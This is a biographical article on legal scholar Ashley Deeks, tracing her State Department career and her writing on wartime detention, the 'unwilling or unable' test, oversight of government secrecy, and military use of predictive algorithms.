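# Ashley Deeks: from State Department lawyer to scholar of national security law and artificial intelligence

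## Legal training and the State Department, to 2010

Ashley Deeks is an American lawyer and a professor at the University of Virginia School of Law who writes about national security, government secrecy and how armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence. She spent about ten years as a lawyer in the US State Department before teaching law, and returned to government in 2021 as a White House lawyer. Her writing on AI draws on that experience. Much of it concerns the kinds of decisions she used to advise on, such as whom a state may detain, and the officials who review those decisions out of public view.

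### Education and clerkship

Deeks's curriculum vitae lists a degree in art history from Williams College in 1993 and a law degree with honors from the University of Chicago in 1998. Chicago elected her to the Order of the Coif, a society for law students in roughly the top tenth of their class. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, she was also comment editor of the law review; comments are articles written by students. In 1997 the review published her own article on judicial estoppel, the doctrine that bars a litigant who has won one case on a claim from asserting the opposite in another.

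In her first job after law school, from 1998 to 1999, Deeks clerked for Edward R. Becker, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Clerks at this level research the disputed points of law, write the judge a memorandum before the hearing and often prepare a first draft of the opinion. She joined the State Department in 1999.

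### The Office of the Legal Adviser

Deeks (2001) explained the choice two years later in *Inside "L"*, writing that she had bought into the cliché that a young lawyer who wants real responsibility should go to the government. "L" is the department's shorthand for the Office of the Legal Adviser, which advises on international law and on the law governing US foreign relations. Its lawyers negotiate and draft international agreements, help to write legislation, and represent the United States before international tribunals. They also work with the Justice Department on lawsuits that involve foreign policy.

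The office is small for that range of work. *The Work of the Office of the Legal Adviser* (2007), an Opinio Juris blog post from inside the office, put its size at about 160 lawyers in early 2007. The U.S. State Department's *Practicing Law in the Office of the Legal Adviser* soon afterwards listed about 175 lawyers in twenty-three sections and reported that the office hired 12 to 14 of nearly 1,000 applicants a year. Each section covers either a region of the world or a subject. An Assistant Legal Adviser runs each one, under four deputies and the Legal Adviser, who reports directly to the secretary of state. Lawyers typically change sections every two or three years, so they become generalists who may start on office leases and be advising on air strikes within a decade.

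Deeks first worked in Buildings and Acquisitions, the section that handles the State Department's contracts and its property abroad. In a 2001 essay, she recalled searching a foreign capital, hours before a closing, for the twenty-one owners of a property the government wanted to buy. She also recalled litigating a million-dollar case on her own and having an ambassador swing an armadillo at her. She was most surprised by how many outsiders her office dealt with, including private lawyers, companies, non-governmental organisations and other agencies, sometimes as clients and sometimes as challengers.

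Her CV lists three sections for 1999 to 2007 without dating her moves between them. If the list is in reverse chronological order, like the rest of the CV, she went from property to Law Enforcement and Intelligence and then to Political-Military Affairs. The law enforcement section handles extradition, in which one country hands a suspect to another for trial, and arranges for governments to share evidence in criminal cases. It also advises on US intelligence activities. Political-Military Affairs deals with armed conflict, the use of force, weapons, and agreements on the legal status of American troops stationed abroad.

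That last section works mainly on the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, which governs how states and armed groups may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two Additional Protocols of 1977. Forces must distinguish fighters and military targets from civilians. They may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must treat the people they capture humanely. The type of conflict determines how many of the treaty rules apply. Nearly all of them apply to a war between states, called an international armed conflict. Far fewer apply to a non-international armed conflict, in which a state fights an armed group or such groups fight each other. This division matters a good deal in practice because most recent American wars have involved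 armed groups.

### Baghdad, 2005

Deeks was legal adviser at the US Embassy in Baghdad from May to December 2005, according to the *Appendix* of contributors to a volume of conference papers. Iraqis were then writing a permanent constitution. The American-led occupation authority had made a new constitutional order one of its main promises from 2003 onwards, as a history from the U.S. Institute of Peace recounts.

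Iraq's interim law allowed only six and a half months for the whole process, with one possible extension of six months. The chairman of the drafting committee wanted to use the extension, and senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators supported him. The US government pressed to keep the original deadline, according to a U.S. Institute of Peace account written soon after the vote. Voters approved the constitution in an October referendum despite widespread Sunni Arab opposition, which the institute took as confirmation of a deep divide in Iraqi society.

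Deeks's biographies place her at the embassy during these negotiations but do not describe her role in them or connect her personally to the American position on the deadline. In 2007, she and Matthew Burton published *Iraq's Constitution: A Drafting History* in the Cornell International Law Journal. A drafting history traces a legal text through its successive versions, which can help judges and lawyers work out what a disputed clause was meant to do. She published a second article that year, in the Whittier Law Review, on the constitution and the rule of law.

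### The fellowship year and the article on detention

In 2007 Deeks took a year's leave from the department as an International Affairs Fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research and membership organisation. She spent the year at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington, where she advised a group on detention policy. She also briefed congressional staff and sat on the advisory committee for a Council report on civil liberties after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

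In 2008 Deeks wrote mainly about what the United States did with people it captured. *Avoiding Transfers to Torture*, her Council report of June that year, covers the transfer of terrorist suspects to countries that might torture them. She wrote that foreign criticism generally did not constrain American practice directly, but that the government should not dismiss it, because the perceived legitimacy of US actions could matter as much as the actions themselves, especially for terrorist recruitment. She also wrote a paper that year on how US courts treat diplomatic assurances, the promises a receiving government makes about how it will treat the person handed over.

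Her most developed work of the period is *Administrative Detention in Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2009), a law review article written in her personal capacity. In it, she examined how states decide to hold people in wartime without necessarily charging them with a crime. She focused on rebels, civilians whom a state considers dangerous, and fighters who do not qualify for prisoner-of-war status, and set aside ordinary prisoners of war.

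The treaty rules on such detention are more detailed for wars between states than for non-international armed conflicts. In a war between states, the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to intern a civilian only for "imperative reasons of security", and sets a similarly strict standard for interning enemy civilians on a state's own territory. The detainee can have a court or board reconsider the decision, with further reviews about every six months. In a non-international armed conflict, the treaties regulate how a state must treat detainees but contain almost no rules on how it should decide whom to hold. Domestic law and human rights law govern that decision instead, though a state can suspend some of the human rights guarantees in an emergency.

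Deeks then looked at what states and coalitions had actually done. Seven of her examples show the spread:

| Detaining force or law | First review | Later reviews | Appeal or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO-led force in Kosovo | Force commander must approve detention beyond 72 hours | Orders of up to 30 days, renewable without limit | No formal appeal |
| Australian-led force in East Timor | Commander must certify the risk after 96 hours | None | None |
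| Multinational force in Iraq | Military lawyer, within 7 days | Every 6 months | Written appeal; a majority-Iraqi board advises the general who decides |
| Israel, illegal combatants law | District court judge, within 14 days | Every 6 months | Supreme Court |
| Sri Lanka, 1979 terrorism act | Advisory board, which appears unable to bind the minister | Orders of 3 months, up to 18 months in total | None |
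| India, 1980 security act | Board of three judges receives the case within 3 weeks | None; one-year limit | Courts check legality, not the facts |
| United States, Guantánamo Bay | Tribunal of three officers | Yearly | Federal appeals court; also habeas corpus from 2008 |

Some of these rules were secret. NATO had not published its Kosovo directive, so Deeks pieced it together from quotations in reports by Amnesty International and the Council of Europe and from a NATO press release. The East Timor ordinance and the standard US forces used to choose whom to detain in Afghanistan were not public either. She relied on an email from an Army lawyer for one detail of the Iraqi appeals board.

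Her proposal was that states adopt five rules for every administrative detention in every type of armed conflict:

1. Detain a person only for imperative reasons of security.
2. Tell the detainee the reasons.
3. Have an independent court or board review the decision at the start.
4. Allow an appeal.
5. Review the case again every six months.

Four of these come from the Fourth Geneva Convention, and the duty to give reasons comes from Additional Protocol I, which the United States has never joined. She did not argue that the law already required all this in non-international conflicts. A new treaty seemed unlikely in the short term, so she suggested that states write the rules into military manuals and domestic law, or declare them official policy.

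The argument is largely practical. A state that applies the same procedures everywhere does not have to decide whether a war such as the one in Afghanistan is international. Fair procedures may keep people from joining an insurgency, and allies can run detention operations together more easily if they start from the same baseline. Deeks also thought the five rules suited armies because the convention's drafters had considered the limits of a fighting force. Here she differed from a 2005 paper by Jelena Pejic, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which listed some fifteen principles and safeguards, including legal representation for detainees. Deeks considered legal representation desirable but very difficult to provide when a state detains thousands of people at a time on a battlefield.

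She also favoured the same rules outside armed conflict, for instance in states of emergency. She saw a danger that a ready-made procedure might tempt governments to detain people whom they could prosecute in the ordinary way, but she judged this incentive marginal and expected a conscientious court or board to take the circumstances into account. This is probably the weakest step in the article. Her own survey had found systems in which only the senior military commander reviewed a detention, and she conceded that nobody could tell without field study whether forces treated internment as exceptional. A later government can also drop a rule that exists only as policy.

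The article left open how confident a reviewer must be that someone poses a threat, and how much the state must tell a detainee when its evidence comes from classified sources. Deeks wrote about detention again about a decade later, as an example of a decision that AI might inform.

### Assistant Legal Adviser for Political-Military Affairs, 2008–2010

Deeks returned to the department in 2008 to run the political-military section, where she supervised eight lawyers and other staff. The Miller Center's *Ashley Deeks*, a profile from a public affairs institute at the University of Virginia, gives her subjects as intelligence, conventional weapons, the rules on when states may use force and how they may fight, and the legal basis for the campaign against al-Qaida. Her CV also lists arms export controls and lawsuits over detainees. Neither source describes the advice she gave, so they do not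 show which government decisions she influenced.

Her work on the law of armed conflict included detention, the subject of her article. A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. A state may also fight on another's territory with that government's consent. American lawyers must also consider domestic law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without congressional approval.

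Conventional weapons are those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. The legal work concerns treaties that ban or restrict particular types, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and cluster munitions. Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In May 2008, more than a hundred states, not including the United States, adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions. Deeks, still a fellow, published a commentary the following month and asked in its title whether there would be a second treaty.

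The conflict with al-Qaida was harder to place in any of these categories. Three days after the attacks of September 11, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which let the president use force against those responsible and those who had harboured them. The text does not name al-Qaida and sets no limit of place or time. Government lawyers therefore had to work out which groups and individuals it covered, and whether the law of armed conflict applied to a fight against a scattered organisation far from any battlefield. Many international lawyers had at first denied that such a fight could be an armed conflict. The Supreme Court added to the government lawyers' work in June 2008, when it held in *Boumediene v. Bush* that detainees at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in federal court through habeas corpus, and judges began to test the government's reasons case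 by case. The scope of the 2001 authority was still in dispute after Deeks left. *Targeting Versus Deprivation of Liberty Under the International Law of Armed Conflict* (Mahnad, 2011) traced a new round of argument to counterterrorism provisions proposed in that year's defence authorisation bill. The dispute bore directly on the detention of Ahmed Warsame and the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki later in the year.

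Intelligence advice is the least public part of the job. A lawyer in this position generally tells officials whether a planned activity is consistent with US statutes, presidential orders and the country's international obligations, and few people outside the executive branch see that advice.

Deeks left the department in June 2010. Biographies differ slightly on how long she had been there. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ashley Deeks* gives "nearly a decade", and the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology's *Ashley Deeks* gives ten years. The dates on her CV span almost eleven years, or roughly ten without the fellowship.

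## Law professor at Columbia and Virginia: work on force and secrecy, 2010–2020

### Academic posts

Deeks went from the State Department to Columbia Law School, where she spent two years as an academic fellow. Such fellowships give practising lawyers time to write the articles that law schools use to judge applicants for teaching jobs. The University of Virginia hired her as an associate professor in 2012. Justia's directory profile, *Ashley Stewart Deeks*, lists that post as lasting from 2012 to 2017, which would put her promotion to full professor in 2017.

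By early 2020 she was the E. James Kelly, Jr.–Class of 1965 Research Professor of Law. This is an endowed chair, a position funded partly by income from invested donations and usually awarded as a distinction. She later moved to another endowed chair.

Several part-time roles kept her close to government and practice. She joined the State Department's Advisory Committee on International Law, where outside lawyers and academics advise her old office. She also became a senior fellow at the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point, and a faculty senior fellow at the Miller Center. She wrote regularly for Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, and joined the board of editors of the American Journal of International Law. According to her American Law Institute member profile, *Ashley S. Deeks*, she also supervised AJIL Unbound, the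 journal's online companion. In 2020 she became director of Virginia's new National Security Law Center.

In 2021, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that works to clarify and modernise the law, gave its Early Career Scholars Medal to Deeks and Francis X. Shen of the University of Minnesota. The institute awards the medal every other year to law professors whose work is relevant to public policy and could improve the law. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, Judge Diane P. Wood, who chaired the selection committee, cited the national recognition Deeks had earned for her work on national security, international law and foreign relations.

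### Force against a group in another country

In May 2011 American forces entered Pakistan without its government's consent and killed Osama bin Laden. Pakistan objected to the "unauthorized unilateral action". US officials suggested that they had given no warning because doing so might have compromised the mission. In *Unwilling or Unable*, Deeks (2012) began with this raid and asked what the law required of a government in the United States' position.

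The "unwilling or unable" test applies when an armed group attacks one state from the territory of another with which the first state is not at war. The attacked state has a right to defend itself, but striking the group means using force inside a country that may have done nothing wrong. The attacked state must therefore first find out whether the other government is willing and able to deal with the group. If it is, outside force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful; if not, the attacked state may use whatever force is necessary and proportionate to end the threat.

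Governments had used this formula for decades, including Israel about Lebanon, Turkey about Iraq and Russia about Georgia. Hardly anyone had explained what it required in practice, such as whether a state must ask for help first or how long it must wait for an answer. Deeks thought this vagueness was harmful because it could deter a state with a good case from acting, for fear of condemnation, and give legal cover to a state with a poor one.

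Deeks proposed six factors to make a loose standard more like a checklist. She collected thirty-nine cases between 1817 and 2011 in which a state had used force on another's territory without consent, and drew the factors mainly from the reasons those states had given. She then applied them to Colombia's bombing of a camp just inside Ecuador in March 2008. The bombs killed Raúl Reyes, second-in-command of the Colombian rebel group FARC, and about twenty other people.

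| Factor | What the attacked state should do | Colombia and Ecuador, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or cooperation | Seek permission or a joint operation first | Colombia did not seek consent, although the two armies had run three joint missions against the FARC |
| Nature of the threat | Weigh the group's size, its leaders and its likely next attacks | The FARC had about 10,000 members and carried out 349 attacks in 2007 |
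| Request and time to respond | Ask the other government to act, unless asking would be futile or dangerous | Colombia made no request; its defence minister said it did not trust Ecuador |
| Control and capacity | Assess whether the government controls the area and has adequate forces | Ecuador had 8,000 personnel on the border, but its army took six hours to reach the camp |
| Proposed means | Judge the other government's plan in good faith and accept it in case of doubt | Ecuador maintained that it could have captured Reyes; it had arrested another FARC leader in Quito in 2004 |
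| Past dealings | Consider earlier requests and earlier attacks | Ecuador claimed to have destroyed 47 camps in 2007 but had apparently detained no FARC members there |

Deeks concluded that the case was close. Colombia's best evidence came from computer files showing that Ecuador's security minister had met Reyes a month before the raid. But Colombian troops found those files in the bombed camp, so the files could support the decision to bomb only if Colombia already had similar intelligence. The Organization of American States condemned the raid in a resolution that did not mention self-defence. Deeks believed that an agreed set of factors would have focused everyone's arguments on the facts that mattered.

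Deeks expected a better test to improve decisions at the margin, because a government that must make certain inquiries before acting may learn something that changes its mind, but she did not expect it to stop a government intent on using force. She had reasoned similarly about detention, where she also proposed procedures that a state could adopt without a new treaty. She again left aside how certain the state must be, although she suggested that "clear and convincing evidence" might strike the right balance.

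Kevin Jon Heller, an international law scholar, made the main objection while the article was still a draft, in *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2011). He liked much of the article as a proposal but thought Deeks had failed to show that the test was already law. Deeks traced the test to the law of neutrality, which lets a state at war attack enemy forces on neutral ground if the neutral government cannot or will not remove them. Heller replied that neutrality law covers wars between states and recognised belligerents, and that it predates the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice had also held that an armed group's attack must be attributable to a state before it triggers the right of self-defence. Heller also listed cases Deeks had left out in which other states or the Security Council condemned this kind of force, including Israel's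 1985 raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis.

Unwritten, or customary, international law requires consistent practice by states and evidence that they act from a sense of legal obligation. In a footnote, Deeks conceded that she had found no state clearly claiming to follow the test out of legal obligation. She had found none rejecting it either, and she argued that a rule invoked so often was the right place to start even if it was not yet custom. Against the court's position, she argued that the Charter's article on self-defence does not specify who must commit the armed attack. She thought the Security Council debates behind the condemnations often reflected anger at apartheid or colonial rule more than a legal judgment.

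Her answer defends the six factors better than it proves the test. By her own count, the attacking state had invoked the test or something close to it in only ten of the thirty-nine cases. She also admitted that the factors would tend to favour states strong enough to strike abroad, because they were drawn from those states' explanations. In an article on cyber conflict, Deeks (2013) called the test's roots "analogical", which is close to what Heller had been saying.

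Lawyers sympathetic to the American position welcomed the work. In *Readings*, a Lawfare post, Anderson (2012) considered it very important for anyone defending a broadly traditional US view of self-defence. The United States relied on the test in September 2014, when it justified air strikes on Islamic State in Syria to the Security Council. In a later post, *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, Deeks and a co-author found that a growing number of states accepted the test but that lawyers still disagreed about whether it had become customary international law. The disagreement continued. In *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, Blum and Goldberg (2022) described opponents who see no place for the test in existing law.

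### Why Congress and the courts fall short

For much of the decade, Deeks wrote about who can restrain the government when it acts on intelligence that the public cannot see, as it usually does when it decides to strike a group abroad. She uses the term "public law values" for the standards that government action should satisfy, including legality, competence, fairness and accountability for mistakes. Voters, reporters and judges can object when officials fall short of these standards in open government, but for classified work that job falls mostly to a few members of Congress and a few judges.

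Congress depends on the executive branch for nearly everything it knows about secret programmes. In *Checks and Balances from Abroad* (2016), Deeks quoted Representative Justin Amash, who complained that members had to guess at the right question and might as well ask whether the government had a moon base. The intelligence committees have small staffs and limited technical knowledge, and their members have little to gain with voters from oversight. In 2013 the committees were supposed to supervise agencies with a combined budget of about $52 billion.

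Judges have traditionally been reluctant to decide national security questions, which they tend to see as the business of the president and Congress or as beyond their competence. Secrecy adds practical obstacles, because people cannot sue over a programme they have never heard of, and the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Even the special court that reviews intelligence surveillance depends on what the agencies tell it. The National Security Agency (NSA) once gave that court an inaccurate account of a phone-records system, in large part because nobody at the agency fully understood how the system worked.

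### Checks from abroad

Deeks therefore looked for nontraditional checks, meaning actors other than Congress and the courts that can restrain secret government action. In 2016 she focused on foreign actors. American agencies needed allies to pursue terrorist groups, leaks had made many operations public, and more intelligence services had to work under detailed statutes. In her account, a foreign act may prompt Congress or executive officials to reconsider a policy, or it may simply leave the executive less room to act.

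Foreign courts can do both. A British appeal court ordered the government to publish what it knew about the treatment of a detainee in CIA custody. The European Court of Human Rights held that Poland had violated the rights of two men whom the CIA had allegedly held there. Such rulings do not bind the United States, but they make its partners more careful about what they help it do. Deeks had earlier described an "observer effect", in which governments soften a policy because a court might review it. But such rulings can come late. The Polish judgments came in 2014, about a decade after the detentions.

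Foreign leaders can also complain in public. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, the German chancellor protested that the agency had monitored her phone, and Brazil's president cancelled a state visit. In January 2014 President Obama announced that the United States would stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. This was a real but narrow concession, because it did little for ordinary foreigners and left the president to decide when the exception applied.

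Deeks's most unusual example was the foreign cybersecurity company. Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow firm, helped to identify Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel. Publishing the details of such a tool makes it much harder to use again. It also gives every member of Congress information that the executive might otherwise have shared only with committee leaders. But a company reports on what it happens to find on its customers' machines, and its disclosures can damage legitimate operations. It may also arouse suspicion because of its home government. In 2017 the United States ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products.

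Allied intelligence services work more quietly, by attaching conditions to their help. Germany told its domestic intelligence service not to give American officials information they could use to locate and attack German citizens. Britain refused to let its bases and airspace be used for rendition, the secret transfer of suspects between countries. An ally can refuse before an operation, whereas a court usually acts afterwards, but the ally has to know what its partner is doing. In 2008, after earlier denials, Britain had to admit that two American rendition flights had landed on its territory of Diego Garcia in 2002.

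The CIA's secret prisons show how this kind of check can work on a classified programme. After September 11, the agency began holding terrorist suspects at hidden sites abroad. Until the day in September 2006 when President George W. Bush acknowledged the programme, the CIA briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee on it, so the other members could do nothing about it. The host governments knew about the sites, and the agency needed their permission to stay. Some grew uneasy and withdrew it, and as Deeks tells it, the CIA then had to end the programme.

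The Senate committee's 2014 report, her source for this, found that press disclosures and legal and oversight concerns had also helped to bring the programme to an effective end by 2006. Reporters had made the prisons a political liability for the host governments, so it is hard to separate the allies' influence from that of the leaks. The host governments had a veto, but they used it late and out of concern for their own position. The agency had held at least 119 people by the time the programme ended.

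Deeks acknowledged two broader limits. Allies restrain the United States only while their own laws protect people better than American law does, and France had expanded its surveillance powers in 2015. Foreign governments also act on their own interests and values, which American voters never chose. She thought the expertise of allied intelligence services partly offset this problem, since they understand the work better than most domestic campaigners do.

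### Secret reasons and necessary partners

In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, Deeks (2017) argued that secret agreements between states often serve useful purposes, and that most of those that had come to light were consistent with the UN Charter. The agreements that governments most want to hide are the least likely to come to light, so this evidence is incomplete. Still, the argument helps explain why she looked for checks that could operate without making everything public.

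Agencies and judges normally give public reasons for their decisions, which can improve the decisions, deter abuse and keep officials closer to the law. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a Yale Law Journal article, Deeks argued that giving reasons has benefits even when only people with security clearances will read them. US law on covert action already works this way. The president must sign a written finding that an operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must report it to the congressional intelligence committees. Someone has to draft the finding, and other officials can question whether the facts support it.

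Deeks called this a "modest yet achievable" check and wanted it to become a regular part of classified decision-making. It is indeed modest, since written reasons did not prevent abuse in 2002, when Justice Department lawyers wrote detailed secret opinions finding the CIA's interrogation methods, including waterboarding, lawful. But the opinions left a record, and in 2004 a new head of the same office withdrew the main one on torture after finding its reasoning badly flawed. Secret reasons are probably most useful when the next person to read them has some independence from the writer.

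The last of these articles, *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks 2020), is about actors who see classified information and can object to abuses on the public's behalf. The familiar surrogates are congressional committees, courts and leakers. Deeks added technology companies, US states and local governments, and foreign allies, all of which the executive needs for cyber, election or counterterrorism operations. They have expertise the federal government lacks, and some control systems that adversaries want to attack. Unlike leakers, they can challenge the executive without revealing its secrets.

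A company that runs a large network can see whether an official's account of an intrusion matches its own data. Deeks identified incentives for companies to demand accuracy, legality and transparency, along with reasons for them to stay quiet. A firm that sells to the government or depends on its goodwill could easily have such reasons. States and localities get their leverage from running American elections. Deeks (2020) published a short version of the argument, *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?*, written after that year's presidential election. She noted that the federal cybersecurity agency placed state and local officials "on the front lines" of election security. Federal officials who want a county to act on a classified warning have to persuade an official who knows the county's voting systems, but that official usually sees only the intelligence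 that Washington chooses to share.

Deeks accepted that all three groups can check abuses only while the executive needs their cooperation. An agency that can run an operation with its own staff, equipment and data doesn't need to ask a company, a county or an ally for help.

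## How she came to write on artificial intelligence, 2018–2020

Deeks began publishing on artificial intelligence in 2018, while she was still writing about secrecy. In UVA Law's *Killer Robots and the Algorithms of War*, a podcast episode from about May 2019, she explained that armies face questions much like those facing judges and police. A judge setting bail has to guess whether a defendant will commit another crime, much as an army holding thousands of people has to guess which of them would go back to fighting. Police chiefs and battlefield commanders both have to decide where to send patrols. American courts and police departments were already using software for such decisions, and Deeks thought that armies, with their huge stores of data, might well follow.

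Diplomats were arguing over lethal autonomous weapons, often called killer robots, which would select and attack targets without a person's approval. In 2019 Deeks thought that a world of such weapons was quite some way off, and that armies could use machine learning in many other ways before then. But in her view the killer robots debate had "taken all of the oxygen out of the room".

She gave a broader account in a webinar for the UVA Law School Foundation, probably in December 2022, since she mentioned that Maryland had just banned TikTok on state systems. She had been researching two subjects, AI in national security and government secrecy in a democracy, and came to see that they overlapped. Citizens already find it hard to judge what their government does in secret, and they will find it harder if officials start using tools that the officials themselves may not understand. Even leaks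 would help less, because any newspaper reader can follow a leaked memo but very few could follow a leaked algorithm.

By 2018, Deeks was already writing about military algorithms and checks on the executive together. Her first long article on military algorithms discusses weak oversight by Congress and the courts, and mentions leaks, disputes between agencies and pressure from allies as further checks.

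Deeks did not say on either occasion that her State Department work had led her to AI, but it is a reasonable inference, since she had advised on the law of armed conflict and written at length about detention. In a footnote to the 2018 article, she cites a 2008 paper of her own for the procedures the United States used to review detentions in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo. Eichensehr (2019), a former colleague from the Office of the Legal Adviser, also saw the value of that background, writing in *Military Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency*, a review of the article, that Deeks combined the experience of an internal adviser with an academic's critical eye.

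### Algorithms in courts and police departments

Deeks worked out the comparison between courts and armies in detail in *Predicting Enemies* (2018), an article in the Virginia Law Review. She had already introduced its argument on Lawfare in April 2018, when fifty AI researchers were boycotting a South Korean university over its new AI weapons lab.

The article is about predictive algorithms, which use past data to estimate what a person or group is likely to do. Some apply a fixed statistical formula. Others use machine learning to work out how much weight to give each fact, based on many past cases with known outcomes. A bail program, for example, learns from the records of people judges released before trial, including who missed court or committed another crime. It can then estimate those risks for someone police have just arrested.

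One group of researchers trained such a program on more than 500,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on 200,000 others. They estimated that judges who followed this kind of advice could cut crime by about 20 per cent by changing which defendants they jailed, without jailing more of them.

Judges also used algorithms in sentencing, such as COMPAS, which scored a defendant's risk of reoffending based on criminal record, family, attitudes and way of life. Police departments used other programs to predict where crimes would happen. One of these, HunchLab, updated its forecasts for every shift, using past crimes, the weather, the location of bars and schools, home games and the phase of the moon.

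Programs that rated individuals were more controversial. Chicago's police ranked about 1,400 people by their chance of being involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim. Another program, Beware, marked people and addresses green, yellow or red. Deeks pointed out that it might give a red code to a pastor who spent his time helping young men with arrest records.

She expected armies to find uses for all of these. American forces had used a predictive algorithm in 2006 to anticipate where insurgents in Iraq would plant bombs, and a Pentagon team was developing software to search thousands of hours of drone video. A program for planning patrols might learn the normal traffic in a neighbourhood and warn a commander when it changed, since residents sometimes know an attack is coming. Intelligence officers had once predicted the Soviet army's movements from its written doctrine. Groups such as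 Islamic State had no such doctrine, so a program that could find patterns in their past behaviour was more attractive.

Much of this was prediction. Deeks had found no evidence that the US military was studying police algorithms, though she acknowledged that it might already have similar ones. When she asked colleagues with military experience about detention algorithms, most found the question interesting, which she took to mean that no army was yet building them.

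### The detention example

Iraq was her main example. American forces held tens of thousands of people there between 2003 and 2009. Deeks suggested that with detailed and accurate records of these detainees, the United States might have made better decisions about whom to hold, whom to release and whom to transfer to the Iraqi government for prosecution. On her description, such a system would work roughly like this:

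1. Soldiers record what they know about each detainee, such as his neighbourhood, tribal ties, associates and suspicious travel.
2. The army keeps track of the people it releases and notes who returns to the fighting.
3. Programmers train an algorithm on these past cases.
4. When another detainee's case comes up for review, the algorithm estimates how likely he is to fight again.
5. Officers weigh the estimate against other intelligence and decide whether the law allows them to keep holding him.

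An invented example shows why the officers' judgment matters. Suppose 1,000 detainees come up for review and 100 of them would fight again if released. An algorithm that correctly flags 80 per cent of those 100, and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 900, will flag 80 dangerous people and 180 harmless ones. If the officers held everyone it flagged, more than two-thirds of the people they held would be harmless.

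Deeks wanted the legal standard for detention to determine what a program predicts. Where the Geneva test of "imperative reasons of security" applies, a program that flagged anyone who posed the slightest threat would be using too low a standard. But her 2009 article on detention had left open how confident a reviewer must be that someone is dangerous. That is a bigger problem with risk scores, because someone has to choose the score above which the army keeps a person locked up.

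The comparison with bail also breaks down in several places:

| | Bail in an American city | Detention in a foreign war |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Hundreds of thousands of cases from one society | Few at first, about people whose society the army may not know well |
| Later behaviour | Courts can see whether police arrest someone again | The army may lose track of people it releases |
| Meaning of the facts | Programmers know the local culture, though police bias can distort arrest records | Carrying a weapon means less in Afghanistan or Yemen, where many men do so |
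| Chance to object | Defendants have lawyers, constitutional rights and appeals | Detainees may not know that an algorithm exists and may have no court to turn to |
| Pressure on the user | Judges usually have more time | Officers may have to act quickly, which makes people more likely to trust a machine |

Poor data had already caused problems in Iraq. Troops collecting information on roadside bombs were more concerned with surviving them than with recording data. Bombs that failed to explode left more evidence, so the military knew more about the least effective bombs. Data from one war may also be misleading in the next. Even within Iraq, a member of al-Qaida posed a different long-term risk from a member of the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia that Deeks described as fighting the United States only opportunistically.

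Deeks saw a further difficulty in translating the law into code, because lawyers disagree about what rules such as proportionality require. She returned to this subject in a book chapter, *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020), in which she predicted that armed forces would come to rely heavily on machine learning in many aspects of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect wartime detainees, also published her post *Detaining by algorithm*.

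The most serious difference is that, as Deeks observed, errors harm the military less than they harm the people it detains or attacks, and those people have little chance of proving that the algorithm was wrong. An army therefore has weaker incentives than a court system to find an algorithm's mistakes.

### The double black box

*Predicting Enemies* already uses the phrase "double black box," which Deeks later made the title of her book. The first black box is the algorithm. In the webinar she explained it with a program that detects lung cancer in X-rays. Programmers show it 500 images labeled as having cancer and 500 labeled as not, then test it on 200 new ones. It may do better than doctors even though nobody can say exactly which features it uses.

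The second black box is the military operation in which officers use the algorithm. Operations mostly take place abroad and much about them is classified, so Congress and the courts can do little to check them. If an army detains someone partly because of an algorithm, outsiders may not know the algorithm exists, and the officers who relied on it may be unable to explain its recommendation.

Deeks asked the military for "strategic transparency" about these tools rather than asking it to give them up, meaning openness about law and policy but secrecy about particular operations. She argued that the military should explain in public why it uses predictive algorithms, what the risks are and how it will stay within international law. It should also say how it tests its data for errors and bias, and how it trains people to question a machine's advice. No decision should rest entirely on an algorithm.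 She also suggested that military doctrine could let officers ignore a prediction, or give it little weight, when they could not explain the basis for it.

Her argument drew on the years after September 11. Secret prisons and harsh interrogation had damaged America's reputation and made allies less willing to cooperate. Later, officials gave speeches on the legal basis for fighting al-Qaida, and in 2016 the White House published a sixty-six-page report on the rules for using force. Deeks thought similar openness about algorithms would bring advice from allies and outside computer scientists, and might make Congress and the courts more sympathetic.

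These precedents support her only in part. The government published much of that material after leaks, lawsuits and demands from Congress, while she wanted the military to speak before anything had gone wrong. A closer match is the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which set out a policy while states were still debating whether to allow such weapons. Deeks also conceded that only the military, and perhaps members of the National Security Council, might be able to check whether the military had avoided biased data. Eichensehr thought that transparency could help with oversight but would not fully solve the problem of missing or biased data.

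By the time of the webinar, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had published principles for the ethical use of AI. Deeks regarded these as a start. She said that Western governments largely agreed on broad aims such as reliability and accountability, and that the more detailed rules were harder to work out.

### Explanations in court

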